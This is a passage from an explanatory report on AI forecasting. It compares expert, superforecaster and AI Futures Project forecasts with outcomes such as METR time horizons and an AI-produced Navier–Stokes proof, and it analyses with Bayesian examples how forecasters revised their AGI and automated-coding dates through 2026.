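| Driving a truck | 2016 | 2027 | Open, but probably late |
| Building a payment-processing website | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Met |
| Fine-tuning a language model unaided | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Met |

The date forecast for truck driving is still a year away, but by 2022 researchers had already moved it later. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than respondents in 2016 for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, and an earlier date only for AI researchers. The three jobs with later dates all involve physical work or dealing with customers.

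By 2023, forecasts had also moved later for 15 of 18 tasks that the organisers had asked about in 2016. This suggests that the first respondents were too optimistic, but the survey's design can also make dates move later. The organisers kept tasks on the list even if AI could already do them, and the curves they fit can't put a date in the past. If respondents don't know that AI has already done a task, its forecast date will move later with every survey.

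It is also hard to prove that a task became feasible later than forecast, because it may have been feasible by the forecast date without anyone demonstrating it.

### A year's progress in three weeks

In spring 2026, LEAP's forecasters made a more precise prediction, estimating the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, already above the public's median forecast.

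The experts' median is close to what the long-run trend would give. Greenblatt estimated that METR's 50% horizon had historically doubled every 210 days. At that rate, 1.5 hours would grow to about 3.5 hours by the end of December. At the 2025 rate, a doubling every 135 days, it would grow to 5.6 hours. The typical expert therefore seems to have expected a return to the older, slower rate.

The question asks for the longest horizon that any model reaches during the year, so later models could only raise the record, though they may have added little. One unusually good model can still make a reasonable forecast look bad. The experts' longer-term forecast also looks too cautious. They gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, but even a doubling every 210 days would take the record from Mythos's level to eight hours by about February 2027.

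### The Millennium Prize

Mathematics is the clearest case of AI arriving earlier than forecast. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof by an internal AI system that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. The proof solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

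ESPAI's respondents had given AI a 50% chance of such a success by 2050, which was 24 years too late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert in 2025 gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 below 30%. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. The median forecast there was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered.

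The event given a 60% chance has happened, so that forecast was not in itself a mistake. The 20% for 2030 is a better test of the experts' timing, but its score will depend partly on the Clay Institute, whose reports LEAP uses to settle the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that Clay accepts a solution only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

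LEAP's question for 2027 will resolve as "no" unless Clay makes a statement in time, even though AI produced the proof in 2026. Clay took seven years to decide on the only previous solution. If it takes that long again, the question for 2030 will also resolve as "no", and the median expert's forecast of 20% will score an excellent 0.04. If Clay decides in time, the same forecast will score 0.64. Some experts may have given low figures because they knew these rules, rather than because they doubted AI.

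One of the best forecasts came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Mayland recalls him saying in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. OpenAI solved one first, about 20 months after he said this. Company heads have also been wrong. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, and it did not.

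AI's solution of a Millennium problem is weaker evidence about full automation than forecasters would have expected. ESPAI's respondents expected such a solution and HLMI at about the same time, as if a machine capable of the first would be close to doing everything else. Yet AI still makes errors in routine office work. Either HLMI is much nearer than respondents thought, or solving a famous mathematical problem was a poor indicator of it. The second explanation better fits AI's uneven results on other work, although the first may also be partly true.

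The circumstances also make the result a little less surprising. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone had expected this problem to be the next one solved, and human mathematicians were already close. Others say the 166-page proof has so far taught them little, because the AI did not write it for people. Explaining a result is part of a mathematician's job, but the forecasting questions covered only solving the problem.

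### How the grade of AI 2027 depends on the measures

*AI 2027* describes one possible future in dated steps, which makes it unusually easy to check. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores each prediction by pace, where 100% means events are on schedule and 50% means they are moving half as fast as predicted. The overall pace was about 65% in February 2026, and by August the project put it at roughly 70% to 90%.

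The figure depends on the method of averaging, even within the February grading. The scenario places some events at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. The last column below shows when those events would happen at each pace.

| Average used | Pace | Start of the scenario's 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| By category, lowest | 58% | April 2028 |
| By category, highest | 66% | November 2027 |
| Mean of single predictions | 75% | August 2027 |
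| Median of single predictions | 84% | May 2027 |

Seven of the 15 single predictions concern computing power, which has grown mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally raises the result. The project prefers to average by category because most of its uncertainty is about how capable AI will be with a given amount of computing power. This is reasonable, but another careful grader could group the predictions differently and get a date that differs by several months.

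The choice of measures matters just as much:

- Coding benchmark: the scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.
- Time horizon: progress was at 104% of the predicted pace on a central run of the original model, but at 66% on the published graph, which contained an error.
- Money: OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June.
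- Coding uplift: this was well behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters later decided that they had overestimated its starting level. The AI Futures Project concedes that this arguably makes the grade too harsh.

In August the project dropped the old predictions about 2025 benchmarks and computing power, and graded uplift inside and outside the companies separately. The rise from 65% therefore doesn't show that AI progress sped up by the same amount. All of these grades also cover only the part of the scenario before AI takes over AI research, so a scenario that is nearly on schedule could still be wrong about what comes next.

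### The thinner record on adoption and jobs

Broad groups of experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would perform on tasks that a computer can score, while people who already expected rapid progress have been roughly right or somewhat too optimistic. Forecasters have made fewer checkable predictions about adoption, and the results are mixed.

Revenue forecasts were too low or too high depending on the forecaster. The 421 people in the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling from an up-to-date starting point would have given only $19.2 billion. *AI 2027* was slightly too low for OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*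 was too high, predicting an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?*, written that spring, put the best figure at $60 billion, and *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* also found revenue well below the prediction.

Revenue doesn't measure how much work customers have handed over to AI. Firms have accurately forecast their own AI use over six months, but use doesn't measure this either. The 2025 survey also asked what share of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2% and the result was about 0.6%, so forecasters who had underestimated spending on AI overestimated public concern about technology.

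Employment forecasts have the weakest record because few precise ones have come due. One was Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, which was at best premature. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, so his forecast runs until 2030. LEAP's median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. Even if that forecast proves correct, it would not show how much of the change AI had caused.

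### Why benchmarks have not settled the argument

Checking a forecast can help decide between two views only if they predict different outcomes, and for benchmark scores they often don't. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast somewhat higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group that expected HLMI later was slightly more accurate, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

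People who agree about benchmark scores can also disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland and Erdil have given dates for full automation that are decades apart, and Epoch AI traces much of the difference to how far each trusts benchmarks to measure progress towards automation. RE-Bench, for example, has well-defined problems and quick feedback, while real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. Even if every forecast of RE-Bench scores proved correct, that might not show whether Lifland or Erdil is right about real research.

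A good short-run record also does not show whose long-run forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The institute plans to repeat the comparison when more questions resolve in 2030, including one on labour force participation in rich countries.

Forecasts of how much AI will be used bear more directly on the disagreement between the two sides, and one of them can be checked at the end of 2027. LEAP's median expert expects driverless cars to provide about 7% of American ride-hailing trips by then. Mayland expects 2.2%, the share that would result if the late-2024 figure of 0.27% doubled every year. He thinks AI's abilities grow quickly but are put to use slowly, because companies have to build the cars and win approval city by city.

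## Revising a forecast and justifying the change

Most people who forecast full automation change their dates long before events can prove them right or wrong. A published date can move for five reasons, some of which don't involve anyone changing their mind about AI.

- New evidence: an AI system does something that the forecaster thought unlikely, or fails to do something that seemed likely.
- A corrected model: the forecaster finds a mistake, or adds something that was missing.
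- A changed definition: the new date is for an easier or harder milestone. Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040 in 2022 was mostly of this kind.
- Different respondents: the organisers of a survey question other people.
- Passing time: the event hasn't happened, so the forecaster has to drop the years that have gone by.

### When nothing happens

Suppose a forecaster thinks that full automation is equally likely to become feasible at any time between the start of 2027 and the start of 2047. The median is 2037. If it still isn't feasible at the start of 2031, 16 equally likely years remain and the median is 2039. The median has moved two years later, although the forecaster has learned only that full automation didn't become feasible in the first four years.

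Lopsided forecasts can move much faster. The invented forecast used earlier gives a 10% chance of full automation by the end of 2030, 35% by 2035 and 50% by 2040. If full automation hasn't happened by the end of 2030, the median becomes 2043, and if it still hasn't happened by the end of 2035, the median becomes 2054. Over those five years the median moves 11 years later, and the median wait grows from 13 years to 19. This change follows from the original forecast, though a newspaper could report it as a dramatic loss of confidence. A forecaster can avoid that misunderstanding by publishing the later medians in advance.

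### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision that a piece of evidence justifies:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The same lopsided forecast puts the odds of full automation by 2035 at 35 to 65. The forecaster will check whether AI's time horizon grows at least eightfold over the next year, which means doubling every four months. Suppose growth that fast is 60% likely if full automation will be feasible by 2035, and 20% likely if it won't. Such growth would triple the odds to 105 to 65, a probability of 62%. Slower growth would halve the original odds, giving 21%. The table's figures depend on the assumption that the result affects only the balance between dates before and after 2035.

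| | Now | After fast growth | After slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | – | 34% | 66% |
| Feasible by 2035 | 35% | 62% | 21% |
| Median year | 2040 | 2034 | 2046 |
| Middle half of the forecast | 2033–2067 | 2031–2045 | 2036–2074 |

The average of the two possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, equals the current probability: 0.34 × 62% + 0.66 × 21% = 35%. This is true whatever numbers the forecaster starts with, because if the average came to 45%, the forecaster would already have reason to say 45%.

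FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) gives a simpler version of the rule, that good Bayesians should not be able to predict the direction of their next update. This is slightly too strong, because one direction can be more likely if a revision in the other direction would be proportionally larger. In the table, a later date is about twice as likely as an earlier one, but the revision to an earlier date is about twice as large. The same rule applies to changes that come from time passing. In the first example, there is an 80% chance that the date moves two years later by 2031, and a 20% chance that automation arrives about eight years early.

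New evidence does not always make a forecast more precise. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast. The project replied that it should on average, but that evidence for a later date might widen the forecast by spreading the probability over more years. The last row of the table shows both effects.

The size of a revision also depends on what the forecaster expected. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) saw no reason in METR's time horizons to change his date, because they had kept doubling every four months, as he expected. The AI Futures Project's forecasters had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, so they moved their dates earlier in response to similar data.

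### What a run of revisions shows

Eli Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060 in 2021. He then moved it earlier five times, to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, by April 2025, 2031. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in 16. This pattern suggests that he was slow to react, but doesn't prove it.

His own account makes it more likely. According to the AI Futures Project, in 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards them. A year later he admitted that he had badly underestimated progress on two tests. A forecaster who moves only halfway to the date the evidence supports at each revision will produce such a run of changes in the same direction. If the evidence supports 2030 and the forecaster starts at 2060, the next three dates are 2045, 2037 and 2034, and the fourth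 will predictably be earlier again.

But a run of revisions in one direction doesn't reliably predict the direction of the next. Lifland's next two revisions were later, to 2033 and then 2035. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast sooner several times between 2018 and the end of 2022, from about 2070 to 2027, then later four times by January 2026, then sooner again. Extrapolating either run would have predicted the next revision in the wrong direction. A run of later dates is also weaker evidence that a forecaster reacts slowly than a run of earlier dates, because the passage of time alone can push a forecast later.

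Demis Hassabis moved his AGI estimates earlier twice in 2026. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in an October interview reported by Tom's Guide. If he expects to keep moving them earlier, he already has reason to give an earlier date, though part of his change may come from a looser definition of AGI. He would not be the only one to have reacted too little, since Todd found that most forecasters of the past 18 months had been too slow.

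### The same forecasters or new ones

FutureSearch tracks its own forecast and those of Metaculus and 13 people from 2023 to April 2026. Most moved their forecasts to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date.

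FutureSearch's tracker follows named people, so it shows that individuals changed their dates. Their agreement isn't much stronger evidence as a result, because they were reacting to the same new coding agents and reading one another's posts. The tracker includes only people who have published at least two dated forecasts with a range, so it leaves out anyone who settled on a date and never revised it. It compares forecasts of when most purely cognitive work can be automated, though FutureSearch admits that this definition fits some of the people included only loosely.

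LEAP avoids varying definitions by asking its panel the same question twice. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, members estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at 8 (of the century), agriculture at 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

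| Average level expected by 2040 | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

Some participants revised their answers by more than the small average change. About 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, so most of the large revisions cancelled out. Surveying different people each time could have produced the same averages, but it would not have shown that about a quarter of respondents had substantially changed their minds. The question is about AI's importance, so the result doesn't show how far LEAP's dates for AGI have moved.

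ESPAI questions a new sample each time. Its 50% year for FAOL moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2116, and we can't tell how much of this came from people changing their minds. A different mix of respondents can have a large effect because opinion on FAOL is so divided. Suppose that optimists give it an 80% chance by 2116 and sceptics give it 10%. The average is 45% if half the sample are optimists and 52% if 60% are. That difference moves the 50% year from after 2116 to before it, even though everyone has kept the same opinion.

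The average curve for FAOL is also so flat that a change of a few percentage points near the middle can move the date by decades. The 13-year change in the HLMI date is better evidence that opinion shifted, because the curve for HLMI is steeper and the respondents are less divided.

### Why Kokotajlo and Lifland moved later, then sooner

In 2025, Kokotajlo first moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028, following an argument about benchmarks that Lifland and a colleague, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing. He suspected that he found it convincing partly because the gains from larger training runs had recently slowed. He moved to the end of 2029 in August, around the time of a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, and to 2030 in November, when events were unfolding more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Lifland's reasons were more about modelling. He moved from 2031 to 2033 in July because of corrections to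 the group's model and evidence that AI was slowing programmers down, then to 2035 in November because of early results from the replacement model.

The passage of time explains little of this. Kokotajlo's median moved by roughly three years while only about one year passed, and his forecast had put far too little probability on AGI arriving in that year for its failure to arrive to explain the difference.

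Several newspapers reported the change as a retreat from a confident prediction, and the AI Futures Project corrected them in January 2026. The articles had compared different kinds of date and had mistaken the default forecast on the group's website, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's. Some also implied that the group had been sure of 2027. A November 2025 note in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explains that 2027 was the authors' most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The group accepted that it had not made its old medians prominent enough and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast first.

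The next revisions brought automated coding closer:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the April change. METR had revised its tests, and the new version showed faster growth. New models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for AC from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Finally, Anthropic's coding tool was earning more than $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release.

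A reader can roughly separate the effects of the two changes to Kokotajlo's inputs by assuming steady exponential progress from a horizon of 1.5 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours. Under those assumptions, AC is 66 months away with the old inputs and 42 months away with the new ones. The faster doubling accounts for 16 to 18 of the 24 months' difference and the lower requirement for 6 to 9, depending on which change is applied first. Kokotajlo's date moved by only about 18 months because growth speeds up in the full model. Most of the revision therefore came from measurements, and a smaller part came from his judgement about what AC requires.

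In August the AI Futures Project began to use coding uplift as its main guide and described the resulting dates as only slightly earlier, which shows that a large change of method can leave a forecast nearly unchanged. The two forecasters' dates also stayed just over two years apart throughout, even though they shared a model and most of their evidence. When a reader of the update by Lifland and colleagues pointed out that the two were not converging, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

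### The November 2026 revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic brought Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) closer together. An SAR is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given an SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, while Lifland's median had been about 2030. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress.

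The group inferred from METR's report that AI progress was already 1.7 times as fast as before. In one method, a form of Bayesian updating, it discarded the simulated futures from its existing model that did not match this speed-up. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of the futures had a speed-up that large by November. Among those that remained, the median date for an SAR was February 2027. The median became later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, which implies slower growth since then.

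Filtering in this way treats the estimate of 1.7 as correct. Suppose instead that METR would report such a large speed-up 80% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it were not. After such a report, someone who had given the speed-up a 4% chance should raise that to 25%. If METR would report a speed-up that was not real only 2% of the time, they should raise it to about 63%. (The 80%, 10% and 2% are invented.) How much to revise the forecast in November therefore depends heavily on how reliable METR's investigation was.

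The model had given this result less than a 4% chance, which is also a reason to doubt the model, and the filtered forecast still relies on that model. The group could not establish why the model had been wrong. However, the group's simpler extrapolations, which don't use the filter, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the case for an early SAR doesn't depend only on the filtered model.

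Others thought people should have revised their forecasts sooner. According to thezvi, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a document published six weeks before. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that many of the November revisions corrected an earlier failure to update, and puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. This criticism is partly fair, but METR's report added outside confirmation, which is worth more than another statement from a company with a motive to exaggerate its progress.

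Some evidence also supported later dates. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's tests implied. This doesn't refute METR's finding, which concerned a different company and the overall pace of progress. But a forecaster who moves to an earlier date because of METR's finding should explain how much weight to give Naam's data.

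### Greenblatt's and Cotra's revisions

In an early 2026 post on the Redwood Research blog, Greenblatt raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, giving 26% as the more exact figure. The post also gives a 30% chance for a weaker milestone, at which a company would rather lose its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Comparing 15% with that 30% would overstate the revision because the two figures are for different milestones.

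Raising the probability from 15% to 26% doubles the odds, from about 0.18 to 0.35. By Bayes' rule, this change is justified if Greenblatt's evidence is about twice as likely in a world where AI research is automated by 2028 as in one where it isn't. That seems reasonable, because several models in a row had exceeded expectations and AI had completed some easily checked programming projects that would take people months or years. Greenblatt also considers evidence against automation by 2028, such as AI's poor judgement about which research to pursue, which was improving more slowly than its other abilities. Greenblatt adds that the figures are unstable and had moved towards later dates in the week before publication.

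The previous summer's evidence had pointed the other way. In August 2025, Greenblatt reported that progress that year was somewhat faster than the historical rate but had not included the very large jumps that had seemed possible, such as an eight-hour time horizon by then.

Forecasts with a range make it easier to see when a revision is due. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast made that January of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Less than two months later, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Even if the time horizon kept doubling at the slow historical rate of roughly once every seven months, it would exceed 30 hours by December, well above the median.

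Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. But METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the previous record was about five hours. Part of the jump could have been measurement error, so a cautious forecaster would have raised the median by less than the headline figure alone would justify.

### What a well-justified revision states

To judge a revised forecast, a reader needs the old and new forecasts for the same milestone, the reasons for the change, and what the forecaster had expected. The table applies these requirements to Wiblin's review of the first half of 2026 and to a Business Times column, *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), which describes the AI Futures Project's November revision.

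| What to state | Wiblin | The Business Times |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone and conditions | Full automation of AI research; conditions unstated | A superhuman AI researcher; omits the condition that nobody slows AI down |
| Old and new forecast | "Plausible" from 2029–2030, now from 2028 | "Five months" sooner, with no earlier date |
| Evidence for the change | Five developments | METR's report |
| What the forecaster had expected | Stated for most of the evidence | Missing |
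| Evidence against the change | AI is still bad at messy real-world work | Only a general remark that experts could be wrong |

Wiblin moved his forecast about a year earlier, citing five developments: the early arrival of useful AI agents, rapid revenue growth, faster research at Anthropic, an unexpectedly large jump in ability with Mythos, and lower running costs than he had thought. He acknowledges that the last of these reverses an argument he made in January. He lists a mathematical result as ambiguous evidence. He also gives four reasons why AGI might still take until the mid-2030s, including uncertainty about whether training on tasks that a computer can check improves AI at other work.

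His revision would be better with probabilities. He calls full automation of AI research "imaginable" in one year and "plausible" in the next, and nobody can score those words for accuracy. He also doesn't say how much of the one-year change comes from each of the five developments, so a reader who rejects one of them can't tell how far to move the date back.

The column's "five months" is wrong. In the original post, that is how far AI's acceleration of research is ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, not how far anyone's forecast has moved. The column should have reported that Lifland's median forecast for an SAR, which assumes nobody deliberately slows AI development, moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of METR's findings.
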